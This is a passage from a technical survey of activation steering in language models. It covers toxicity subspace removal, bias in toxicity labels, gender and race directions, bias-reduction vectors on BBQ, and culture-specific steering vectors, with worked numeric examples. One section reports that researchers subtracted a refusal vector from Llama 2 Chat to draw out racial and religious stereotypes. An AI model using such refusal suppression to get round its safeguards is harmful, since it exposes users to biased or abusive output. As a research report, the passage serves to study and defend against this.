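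For each toxic token they computed a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation h would raise that token's log-probability fastest. They scaled the gradients to length one, stacked them, and used SVD to find the k leading directions. If V is a table with these directions as its columns, the new activation is

h' = h − βVVᵀh

The product VVᵀh is the part of h that lies in the subspace, and β is the fraction of it to remove. With one direction and β = 1, the formula reduces to the ablation formula h − (h·u)u. In the three-number model, let the columns of V be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For h = (2, 1, 5), the part in the subspace is (1.2, 1.6, 5). Removing half of it gives h' = (1.4, 0.2, 2.5).

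The gradients probably span many dimensions for a reason unrelated to toxicity. Since the last step scores each word w by h·γ(w), the gradient for a toxic word y is

γ(y) − Σ P(w)γ(w)

Each gradient is the word's vector minus the average vector of all the words the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Swear words have different vectors, and the average changes with the context. The gradients would therefore vary widely even if a single direction in an earlier layer determined whether the output was abusive.

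Singh and colleagues set k to 1,024 for all four of their models and tested no smaller number. Toxicity here is a percentage.

| Model | Share of all dimensions | β | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 0.5 | 50.4 → 31.4 | 7.71 → 9.19 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 25% | 0.6 | 39.3 → 25.9 | 8.96 → 12.18 |
| GPT-J-6B | 25% | 0.3 | 50.9 → 36.2 | 13.35 → 15.31 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 0.1 | 54.3 → 53.9 | 30.01 → 30.16 |

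The method worked on the three larger models, and average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and comprehension hardly changed. It did almost nothing for GPT-2 Medium. That model has only 1,024 numbers per token, so a subspace of 1,024 dimensions is the entire space. VVᵀh then equals h, and the formula reduces to h' = 0.9h. Shrinking an activation by a tenth slightly evens out the word probabilities but leaves the most likely word the same. This is a simpler explanation than the one Singh and colleagues give, which is the limited capacity of small models.

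Other results for GPT-2 Medium also contradict the capacity explanation. Lee's single probe vector nearly halved the model's toxicity. In Singh's comparison, an earlier method lowered toxicity from 54.3% to 24.5% by removing a separate small subspace at each layer.

None of these studies compared the same intervention with one direction and with several at an equal loss of fluency. The most useful missing experiment would run GLOSS with only its leading direction and then add the others one at a time. There is good evidence that toxic vocabulary occupies several directions, but not yet that intervening on several reduces toxicity more than intervening on one. When and where to intervene may matter as much as the number of directions, since Singh and colleagues got lower toxicity and lower perplexity from the same kind of projection when they applied it only where a classifier predicted a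 toxic token.

### What the label contains

"Toxic" covers insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on people for their identity, which often occur separately. "I know where you live" can be a threat without any rude words, while "this damn printer" contains a swear word but insults nobody. A probe trained on a yes-or-no label has to summarise all of these with one vector, as does a difference of means. The difference of means gives the most weight to whichever kind is most common in the data. If nine in ten toxic comments contained swearing and one in ten a threat, the vector would mostly represent swearing.

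One of Duan's examples shows how poorly the toxicity label can match abuse. The prompt begins a woman's account of a man who "shoved his hand" somewhere. Unedited GPT-J continued with a report of sexual assault, which the classifier rated 0.973 for toxicity. After the GLOSS edit, the model wrote that the man reached into her coat pocket for her phone, and the rating fell to 0.008. The edit counts as a success because it turned the assault into an attempted theft, even though reporting an assault is not abusive.

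Toxicity labels also depend on who is speaking. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The human labels were part of the problem, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its dialect. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Baker and colleagues, 2021) found that a public toxicity classifier also made errors on words tied to particular regions.

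A calculation shows how such errors get into a steering vector. Suppose a model represents each text with two numbers. The first is 1 if the text is abusive and 0 if not, and the second is 1 for African American English and 0 for standard English. Of 1,000 comments, 900 are in standard English and 100 are in African American English, and a tenth of each group is abusive. The annotators mark all the abusive comments as toxic, but also 30 of the 90 harmless comments in African American English.

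| Label | Comments | Average abuse | Average dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 130 | 100/130 = 0.77 | 40/130 = 0.31 |
| Non-toxic | 870 | 0 | 60/870 = 0.07 |

The difference of means is (0.77, 0.24). Subtracting 1.3 times this vector takes a text from abusive to harmless, but also moves it 31% of the way from African American English to standard English. Abuse and dialect are both perfectly linear in this model and lie at right angles, so the entanglement comes entirely from the labels.

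Removing more dimensions could make the problem worse. In this example, removing both directions would erase the dialect completely. The real subspaces also contain more than abuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top words for the second direction that GLOSS removes include "male" and "female", and in GPT-J they include "males" and "Females". Lee and colleagues noted that their third SVD direction was gendered and attributed this to the dataset and the model.

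The usual evaluations would probably miss this kind of bias. Duan and colleagues, like Yang and Singh, scored toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier trained on comments from the same series of competitions that supplied the data for the probes. If those comments have biased labels, a model that stops writing in a dialect could look less toxic. The teams measured perplexity on Wikipedia, which is written almost entirely in standard English, so a loss of fluency in African American English would hardly affect the result.

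This weakens the contrast between toxicity as a simple concept and culture as a complex one. What counts as offensive varies between communities, and the probe learns the judgements of whoever labelled the comments. A single toxicity vector can therefore carry part of a cultural bias, and subtracting the vector at every token would apply that bias to everything the model writes.

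## Stereotypes about social groups

Researchers use "gender bias" to mean at least three things, which a language model could represent in different ways. The first is a group attribute, which is a fact about a person, such as being a woman. The second is an association between that attribute and something else, such as between women and nursing. The third is a biased decision, which is a choice that depends on the attribute when it shouldn't, such as naming the woman as the secretary in a story that doesn't say who the secretary was.

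A steering vector for a social attribute, a stereotype or a biased decision need not control the other two. A model needs to represent gender to use the right pronouns, and it can represent the fact that most nurses are women without assuming that a particular nurse is a woman. It can also make a biased decision based on a name or a dialect when the text never mentions the group. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* builds its gender bias axis from "He is" and "She is" pairs, which differ only in gender and contain no stereotype.

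### Gender in word vectors

The argument about a gender direction began with word vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied principal component analysis to ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". One component accounted for most of the variance, and they used it as the gender direction. They removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally similar to both words in a pair. Human raters judged 19% of the analogies generated from the original vectors to be gender stereotypes, compared with 6% of those generated from the adjusted vectors.

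Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that debiasing word vectors hid gender bias without removing it. They took the 500 words originally most biased towards each gender and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

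A model with two numbers per word can reproduce this result. In this model, "she" is at (1, 0) and "he" is at (−1, 0), "nurse" and "receptionist" are at (0.3, 1), and "engineer" and "captain" are at (−0.3, −1). The difference between "she" and "he" lies along (1, 0). Removing that direction from the occupations moves "nurse" and "receptionist" to (0, 1) and "engineer" and "captain" to (0, −1). Each occupation is now equally far from "she" and "he", but the occupations still form the same two clusters.

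The average difference between the female-leaning and male-leaning occupations is (0.6, 2). Removing that direction instead moves all four occupations to (0, 0), so the clusters disappear. One direction is enough to remove the association in this example, but it isn't the direction that separates "she" from "he".

Gonen and Goldberg showed that a direction built from explicitly gendered words misses much of the gender association, but they did not show that the association needs many directions. Their clusters matched the words' original gender leanings so closely that the two groups almost certainly still had different averages. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' single projection removes this kind of difference.

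Manzini and colleagues (2019) extended the method to race and religion in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*. Because they used three groups for each, such as Jewish, Christian and Muslim, they replaced pairs of opposites with sets of three matching words. They subtracted each set's average from its word vectors and used principal component analysis to find a subspace to remove. Three word vectors can form a triangle, like the regions A, B and C earlier, so removing one direction may not be enough.

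### A gender direction in language models

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, looked for a single gender direction in eight chat models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. They acknowledged that gender has many aspects but assumed that a model encodes femininity and masculinity along one dimension. They expected this dimension to cover both explicit words such as "she" and stereotyped traits.

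Their method needs no human labels. The model reads a sentence and answers which gender it describes, and the researchers compute a disparity score from the probabilities of its next word:

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

Sentences with scores between −0.05 and 0.05 count as neutral. If m is the average activation for neutral sentences, the vector for femaleness is

v(F) = Σ s(h − m) / Σ s

where the sums cover the sentences that score above 0.05. The researchers compute a vector for maleness in the same way from those below −0.05, scale both vectors to length one and subtract one from the other.

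The weights reduce the influence of sentences that barely suggest a gender. Suppose m is (0, 0), one sentence with a score of 0.9 has the activation (3, 0), and another with a score of 0.1 has (0, 4). Their ordinary average is (1.5, 2), whose second coordinate is larger. The weighted average is (2.7, 0.4), which lies almost entirely along the first coordinate.

To intervene, Cyberey and colleagues ablate the gender direction u and then add a chosen amount of it:

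h' = h − (h·u)u + λu

The table gives the results for λ = 0, which is plain ablation. Any other value of λ moves every activation to position λ along u. The bias score is the root mean square of the disparity scores, and the correlation is between the disparity scores and the activations' positions along the weighted vector.

| Model | Correlation | Original bias score | Difference of means removed | Weighted vector removed |
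|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The weighted vector did better than the difference of means in six of the eight models. In Llama-3.1-8B, an activation's position along the vector predicted the model's answer almost perfectly, but removing the vector only halved the bias score. Other directions may carry the same information, or a position of zero may not be neutral in that model.

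The bias score also measures something other than stereotyping, because Cyberey and colleagues replaced gendered words with neutral ones in only half of their dataset. If a sentence still contains "she", "female" is the right answer to the question about gender, and preventing the model from giving that answer removes information about gender rather than a bias.

Their tests on other tasks are more informative. In one, Qwen-1.8B filled in a missing pronoun in sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. The neutral pronoun was the most likely on average when λ was near zero. Female pronouns became more likely at positive values of λ, and male pronouns at negative values.

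One vector, u, can control three outcomes if one of them is a default. Suppose an activation's position along u is x, and the model gives "she" a score of x, "he" a score of −x and "they" a score of 0.5. "They" has the highest score whenever x is between −0.5 and 0.5. Its score stays fixed because it comes from parts of the activation that the intervention does not change.

In another test, the same model predicted a person's job from a first name and a workplace. Names commonly given to women and men produced different positions along the gender direction, and the largest gaps in healthcare were for "nurse" and "doctor". Ablating the direction narrowed the gaps for most of the common job titles. This is the paper's clearest evidence that using a vector for an attribute can weaken an association, but it comes from the smallest of the eight models.

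The direction transferred to new tasks better than its zero point. In an earlier version of the paper, Cyberey and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between position along the direction and bias on the pronoun task. But most sentences had positive positions, including many for which the model preferred male pronouns, so the intervention did not correct those sentences properly. Increasing its strength by half didn't help. The correction improved when they first shifted the activations by the average of a third of the new examples. An engineer using this method may therefore need a sample of texts from each new task, even if one direction works for all of them.

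Cyberey and colleagues then applied the method to race in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. They gave the models texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English and asked for the most likely race based on the dialect. After ablation, words for Black and White people were about equally likely. In the published version, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), they conclude that the method generalises to racial bias.

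This evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The test measured whether the model named a race, not whether it relied on a racial stereotype. It covered only two groups, and the researchers caution that one dimension cannot fully capture race. The vector could also represent dialect. If so, it might have little effect on how a model treats a person whom a standard English text describes as Black.

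*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses vectors of this kind to study decisions. The researchers steer a model on each test case at strengths from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.2. If the decision changes while the text stays the same, the decision depends on something the vector changes. But the gender data describe people in the third person, while the race data contain first-person writing in two dialects. The gender vector may therefore represent the person described, and the race vector the person writing. If the race vector changed a hiring decision, that would not necessarily show how the model treats a Black applicant described by someone else.

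### One vector for each kind of bias

*Shifting Perspectives* builds its vectors from decisions instead of attributes. It uses the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In one example, a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old have a meeting scheduled, and the question is who forgot about it. Half of the questions contain enough information to answer them, and the other half do not, so the right answer to those is that nobody can tell.

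The researchers trained eight vectors for Mistral 7B, each on 300 contrastive pairs about one kind of bias. The two texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter, and the one with the less stereotyped answer is the positive example. For six of the eight kinds, the researchers got better results by starting each text with an instruction to consider that bias. Each vector is the first principal component of the activation differences. They chose its layer and strength on separate questions, then tested it on 600 new ones.

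| Kind of bias | Unmodified accuracy | Prompt asking for fairness | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40.5% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 67.3% |
| Appearance | 51.8% | 61.8% | 51.2% | 62.3% |
| Disability | 52.3% | 61.0% | 50.5% | 66.0% |
| Gender | 53.0% | 56.3% | 59.5% | 67.0% |
| Nationality | 57.5% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 69.3% |
| Race | 55.5% | 62.2% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Religion | 51.2% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 58.0% |
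| Socioeconomic status | 55.3% | 63.8% | 59.0% | 65.3% |

Steering gave the best result for every kind of bias except religion and raised accuracy by 12.8 percentage points on average. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 50.7% to 46.8%. Fine-tuning lowered it to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Fine-tuning evidently damaged the model, so outperforming it is weak evidence for steering.

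The vectors worked less well on StereoSet, which compares the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped text. Its score, ideally 100, combines lack of bias with general language ability. Steering raised the score from 58.2 to 62.5 for gender and from 65.9 to 68.9 for race, but lowered it from 87.6 to 83.5 for religion. Fine-tuning scored higher on all three. On CLEAR-Bias, which uses prompts designed to provoke stereotyped answers, the religion vector raised the share of non-stereotyped answers from 65.5% to 73.3%, more than any other method.

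The number of religions does not seem to fully explain the religion vector's poor results on BBQ and StereoSet. Nationality also has many values, but its vector gave the highest accuracy on BBQ, and the religion vector succeeded on CLEAR-Bias.

A single vector can work for nationality because it only has to separate more stereotyped answers from less stereotyped ones. The contrastive pairs differ in this way however many nationalities appear in the questions. If the model represents "this answer relies on a stereotype" along one direction, the same vector could correct the answers to a question about a Nigerian and one about a Norwegian. The result is therefore evidence about how the model represents a biased decision, not about how many dimensions it uses to represent nationality or the associations with each country.

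Some of the improvement could come from a general preference for saying that the answer is unknown, so the vectors might not represent stereotyping. A model that always chose that option would score about 50%, which is more than the unmodified model scored on age. The steered scores are all higher than 50%, so the steered model wasn't only doing this. Separate scores for the answerable and unanswerable questions would show how much this preference contributed.

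### One vector for several kinds of bias

Using a separate vector for each kind of bias supports a modest version of the single-direction view, that one direction is useful for each kind. It also allows for the possibility that "social bias" is not one concept, although the eight separately trained vectors could still point in nearly the same direction.

In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested a single vector for all the kinds of bias in BBQ. They took ten questions from each of 11 categories, including two that combine race with gender or socioeconomic status. For each question, they subtracted the activation for the biased answer from the activation for the unbiased one, and averaged the 110 differences. The method adds the vector only if a linear classifier detects bias in the activation at the last token.

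The table shows their results without example questions in the prompt. UNQOVER is another set of questions about stereotypes. The CrowS-Pairs score measures how strongly a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in a pair. A score of 50 means no overall preference.

| Model | BBQ accuracy | UNQOVER accuracy | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.2% → 46.3% | 7.0% → 19.7% | 67.8 → 66.5 |
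| Llama-2-13B | 48.6% → 74.0% | 34.0% → 53.0% | 70.9 → 69.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% → 90.2% | 20.8% → 58.0% | 67.8 → 66.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.3% → 65.4% | 16.2% → 43.1% | 69.5 → 68.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 63.7% → 77.7% | 41.4% → 49.1% | 69.9 → 69.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2% → 73.4% | 33.1% → 54.1% | 71.5 → 71.1 |

Li and colleagues raised Mistral's accuracy on BBQ by 11.2 points with one pooled vector, close to the average gain from eight separate vectors in *Shifting Perspectives*. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different versions of Mistral and different test sets. Li and colleagues also used all 58,492 BBQ questions to train and validate their classifier, so their BBQ results are a weak test of how the method handles new questions. Their gains on UNQOVER are better evidence that the method generalises.

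The preference for stereotyped sentences fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points, even in models whose accuracy on the questions rose by 20 points or more. The vector may change whether a model relies on a stereotype but leave the association in place. Another possible explanation is that the classifier, which Li and colleagues trained on answers to multiple-choice questions, rarely detects bias in ordinary sentences, so the method rarely adds the vector. Running the sentence test with the vector always on would distinguish the two explanations.

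Lu and Rimsky (2024), in *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, built separate vectors for gender, race and religion from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, then compared them. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the gender and race vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. If their remaining parts are unrelated, the two vectors share a component that accounts for about 80% of each one's squared length.

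All three pairs of vectors were less similar in the base version of Llama 2, before its training as a chat assistant. Lu and Rimsky suggest that this training taught the model to group different biases as topics it should refuse to discuss. All three vectors also had negative cosine similarity with a refusal vector.

An opposition to refusal could explain part of the similarity between the bias vectors, but probably not all of it. Suppose the gender and race vectors both have a cosine of −0.5 with refusal. Removing the refusal direction from both would change the cosine between them to

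(0.8 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.73

The similarity would disappear only if their cosines with refusal were close to −0.9. The remaining shared component could represent stereotyping in general or a feature of the question format common to all the datasets.

The steered model's behaviour was harder to predict from these angles. When Lu and Rimsky gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The woman worked as a", adding a bias vector made it refuse to complete them, even though each bias vector points partly away from refusal. Later layers probably detected the biased content and triggered the refusal. Lu and Rimsky got more biased text on race and religion only when they also subtracted the refusal vector.

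With refusal suppressed, the gender vector produced no stereotype in Lu and Rimsky's examples, since the model made both the woman and the man doctors. The race vector made the woman a teacher and the man a software engineer. It also made the model complete the sentence about a Muslim man with "terrorist", which the religion vector had not done. These are single completions, so they show that a vector can affect another kind of bias but not how often this happens. Lu and Rimsky had more examples for race than for gender or religion, which may explain why the race vector had a stronger effect.

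### Effects on other biases

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured such side effects more systematically in the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered the model with each of 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model kept most of its general ability between −5 and 5, so they looked for changes in bias within that range.

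One feature was active in discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased gender bias on BBQ by 10% and age bias by 13%. The researchers had selected features by the texts in which they were active, but those texts did not reliably predict the features' effects when added. A feature for discussions of gender bias might make gender more prominent in the answer without making it fairer.

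Some side effects may reflect real associations in the training text. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased it by only 3.9%. People who hold one of these views often hold the other, and a model trained on their writing could learn that connection. Even a perfectly accurate vector for opposition to abortion might then affect answers about immigration.

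Steering towards the features "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower bias scores on all nine dimensions of BBQ. At a strength of 5, the balance feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, but it reduced the overall bias score by only about 3%. Accuracy stayed about the same with the balance feature and may have fallen slightly with the neutrality feature.

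These results resemble those for the pooled vector in *FairSteer*. One direction can reduce many biased decisions, perhaps by making the model guess less often. This doesn't show that age, disability and race share one representation. A judge who learns to ignore irrelevant facts about defendants can become fairer to several groups and still know which defendants are old and which are disabled.

Anthropic's measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers. In a limited comparison, they found that changing the prompt had off-target effects on political questions similar to those of steering. Since such effects can occur without adding a vector, the effects alone are not enough to show that the vector has too few dimensions.

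Researchers could test whether social bias is one concept or several by applying each of the eight vectors in *Shifting Perspectives* to all eight kinds of bias. If the vectors had cosines of 0.8 with each other, as the gender and race vectors did in Llama 2 Chat, one shared direction would account for about 82% of each vector's squared length. The race vector should then reduce age bias nearly as well as the age vector does. If each vector reduced bias only on questions about its own kind of bias, the case for several concepts would be stronger. *Shifting Perspectives* lists interactions between kinds of bias, and steering along several components at once, as future work.

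### People who belong to more than one group

A model can, on average, treat women the same as men and Black people the same as White people, yet treat Black women worse than those averages suggest. Cyberey and colleagues warn that their one-dimensional approach could hide such differences. They cite research on "fairness gerrymandering", in which a system looks fair for each attribute separately but is unfair to smaller groups defined by a combination of attributes.

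Earlier work on language representations gives some reason for concern. In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2021) looked for traits associated with people who belong to two groups but not with either group alone. For example, a trait may be associated with Black women but not with women in general or Black people in general.

If the representation of a Black woman is the sum of a gender vector and a race vector, two directions are enough for all four combinations of these groups. An extra direction is needed only when the representation of a combination includes something the two vectors don't capture.

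Suppose a model uses three numbers. The first is 1 for women and −1 for men, the second is 1 for Black people and −1 for White people, and the third is the product of the first two.

| Group | Activation | Gender and race directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| White women | (1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Black men | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| White men | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

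After an engineer removes the gender and race directions, the model's average activation is the same for women and men, and for Black and White people, if Black women, Black men, White women and White men are equally large groups. But the model can still distinguish Black women from both White women and Black men, and a later layer could use that difference in a decision. Tests that compare only women with men, or only Black people with White people, would not detect this difference.

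Labelling the four groups separately would allow LEACE to find the third direction. A researcher could also measure the interaction directly by combining the average activations of the groups:

Δ = Black women − White women − Black men + White men

If the gender and race vectors add up, Δ is zero. In the example it is (0, 0, 4), which lies entirely along the direction that the two separate vectors miss. With real data, a researcher would have to compare the length of Δ with the length that sampling noise alone would produce, and then steer along Δ to test whether it affects the model's decisions.

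## What a model knows about cultures

Cultural knowledge is what a model can state about a place's customs, foods, people and norms. It differs from cultural values, which are the preferences a model shows when it must choose. A model can describe a Japanese wedding accurately without showing preferences typical of people in Japan.

A model can also fail to use knowledge it has. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. A model's knowledge of how countries differ may therefore take up a different number of dimensions than its default towards one country.

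### Telling 22 countries apart

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations distinguish cultures, using countries as a stand-in. They collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries, about half from a database of web text and half from GPT-4.1. For the test, a language model removed country names, nationalities and place names, so "Gelato is a must-try in Italy" became "Gelato is a must-try".

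A linear classifier then predicted the country from Gemma-2-9B's activations with a macro-F1 of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. Macro-F1 is the average of 22 scores, one per country, each combining the share of the country's statements that the classifier finds and the share of its answers for that country that are right. Macro-F1 exceeded 30% at every layer and tended to rise in later ones. No classifier could come close to 100%, because statements such as "tea is popular" fit many countries. The labels also overlap, since England, Scotland and the United Kingdom are three of the 22.

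This is good evidence that the country information is linear. It is also evidence against a single dimension, but the number of classes alone doesn't rule one out. A linear classifier for many classes gives each class its own weights and constant, so it can divide a line into 22 segments. If Gemma placed the countries in a row with clear gaps between them, one direction could in principle be enough to distinguish them.

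The sparse autoencoder features that Khanuja and colleagues found make it unlikely that the countries lie on a single line. A feature is active when an activation's position along one direction passes a threshold. If the countries lay on a line, a threshold would select every country beyond some point, so only the countries at the two ends could have features of their own. But layer 35 of Gemma has one feature for French cuisine, another for Indian cuisine and institutions, and a third for Middle Eastern cuisine, which is most distinctive of Turkey. Separate features for three countries require at least two dimensions.

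Other features are active for groups of countries. China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand share several, while Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share one for olives and olive oil. A tea feature is active for 18 of the 22 countries, most strongly for England, China and Turkey. Turkey groups with Greece on olives and with England on tea, which is hard to reconcile with a single order of countries. The averages for 22 countries span at most 21 dimensions, and shared features could make the number much lower.

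The features represent what people write about a country, which may be a poor guide to its culture. Russia's most distinctive features are about sanctions and international relations, while France's and Italy's include food.

### A separate vector for each country

Khanuja and colleagues built their steering vectors from these features. They kept those with the highest mutual information with the country label, which measures how much knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the country. Averaging the features over a country's statements gives a prototype p. The difference for a target country is

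δ = p(target) − mean of p(other countries)

The sparse autoencoder's decoder turns δ into a steering vector v by summing the features' directions, each weighted by its entry in δ. The researchers computed v for every layer and added αv to that layer's activations.

They illustrate the prototypes with an invented example that has three features, for rice, baseball and tea.

| Country | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
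|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

The mean of the American and British prototypes is (0, 2.17, 2.5), so the difference vector for Japan is (4.67, −2.17, −0.83). Adding this vector promotes rice and suppresses baseball. It also slightly suppresses tea, although tea is part of the Japanese prototype, because the British prototype contains much more of it. A vector built this way promotes what is distinctive about a country, which can differ from what is common there.

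This difference points from the centre of all the prototypes to the target's corner, like the vector that reached region B on the triangle. Each country therefore needs its own vector.

Without steering, Gemma's responses to creative prompts such as "Write me a short story about a boy and his kite" mostly resembled the Anglophone prototypes. The closest match was the United States for 33.1% of responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. An index of how unevenly the responses were spread over the 22 countries fell from 0.333 to 0.115 when the prompt began with "I am from" and a country name, and to about 0.05 with steering. The last figure is weaker evidence of a more even spread, because steering adds the same features that the index measures.

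Ratings of the text are better evidence. Two language models compared steered responses with responses to prompts that named the country. Both judges rated the steered response higher for cultural faithfulness in 48% of comparisons and the prompted one higher in 24%, and the rest were ties. For rarity, meaning less widely known cultural details, the steered response won 53% and the prompted one 17%. Adding the vector to a prompt that named the country raised the win rates to 55% for faithfulness and 59% for rarity.

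The comparison somewhat favours steering. For each country, the researchers chose the smallest strength at which the steered responses scored higher than those to the explicit prompt. The explicit prompt also contained no request for local details. A response with no Thai details may be better for a user who says "I am from Thailand" and wants an explanation of photosynthesis, but it would score lower.

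Results varied by country. Steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 3, while steering towards Egypt won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt also named the country, steering towards Egypt won 13 and lost 5. The vector for Egypt may contain relevant details without being specific enough to identify the country. Steering towards Japan also moved responses closer to the prototypes for South Korea and China.

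Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, give more direct evidence that representing countries takes several directions. They built vectors for Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa in Gemma 4 31B, each from 200 pairs of sentences, one about the country and the other about a Western counterpart. Each vector was a difference of means scaled to length one, which they added at layer 24 while the model responded to 40 prompts that named none of the four countries. When a prompt asked about the nickname of "this country's" football team, the unsteered model named Australia's Socceroos. With the Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa vectors, it correctly named the Super Eagles, Black Stars, Harambee Stars and Bafana Bafana, respectively.

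At a strength of 50, between 68% and 88% of responses matched the vector's own country, compared with about 3–8% for random vectors. A response counted as a match if either a keyword list or a language model linked it to that country. When both were required, the best rates were 44–62%. All four vectors had the same length and strength, so if they had lain on one line, they could have produced at most two different results.

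The vectors probably also share a component, since Said and Shock subtracted the same baseline, the West, from each country. At a strength of 30, the Ghana vector produced Nigerian content in 39.1% of responses and Ghanaian content in 38.6%. At 50, the Nigerian share fell to 15.0%. Said and Shock did not compare steering with naming the country in the prompt.

### One vector for local answers

A vector that corrects a model's cultural default may not need to represent any particular country. Veselovsky and colleagues studied this default with nearly 12,000 questions about names, cities and customs in Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each question had two options, one of which was always American. For example, one question asked whether someone "here" is more likely to be called Sergey or Bill. The researchers asked each question in the local language without naming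 a country, and in English after a sentence such as "I live in Russia".

Most models chose the local answer much more often when the prompt named the country. The increase was 35 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B and 22 for the larger Gemma-2-27B, and reached 68 for one multilingual model in Bengali. Even a single word such as "borscht" or "rickshaw" at the start of the prompt produced most of this increase. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of the errors the models made without such cues.

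The steering vector for each culture in Gemma-2-9B was the average activation with the sentence about residence minus the average without it. The "universal" vector for each culture was the average of the vectors for the other four, so the one used in the Russian test contained no Russian examples.

The universal vector raised the share of local answers by 8.5 points on average, compared with 14.2 points for a culture's own vector. But the test offered only two options, so the universal vector might have represented "choose the answer that isn't American". The researchers therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each culture.

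| Culture | No vector | Universal vector | Own vector | Country named in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

The average gain was 15.3 points with the universal vector and 25.0 points with a culture's own vector. In both tests, a vector built without any examples from the culture achieved about 60% of the gain.

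Adding the same vector could produce different answers for different cultures. Suppose the American answer has a score of 1, and the answer that fits the prompt's language has a score of x, the activation's position along one direction. Adding a vector that raises x above 1 then makes the model give the Russian answer to a Russian prompt and the Turkish answer to a Turkish one. In this example, the direction contains no information about Russia or Turkey, and later layers get that information from the rest of the activation. A model could therefore represent whether to answer locally in one dimension, even if it needs many to represent countries.

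This is the strongest evidence for a single vector in the research on culture, but it is preliminary. Veselovsky and colleagues say that they did not rigorously evaluate the universal vector. They tested it on one model and five languages. They also picked the best layer and strength for each culture from a range, and this kind of selection tends to inflate gains. Even so, most of the gap between the model's results with and without the explicit prompt remained. Since every pair of prompts differed by a sentence about where the user lives, the shared component might represent the presence of such a sentence.

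The results for the United States are particularly hard to interpret. Its universal vector is the average for the other four countries. In the two-option test, this vector worked best at a strength of −2, so the researchers had to subtract it to get more American answers. This would be expected if the vector represented "not American". In the five-option test, it worked best at +2, which fits a vector for local answers. The average may contain both components, and the layer and the form of the question could then determine which has more effect.

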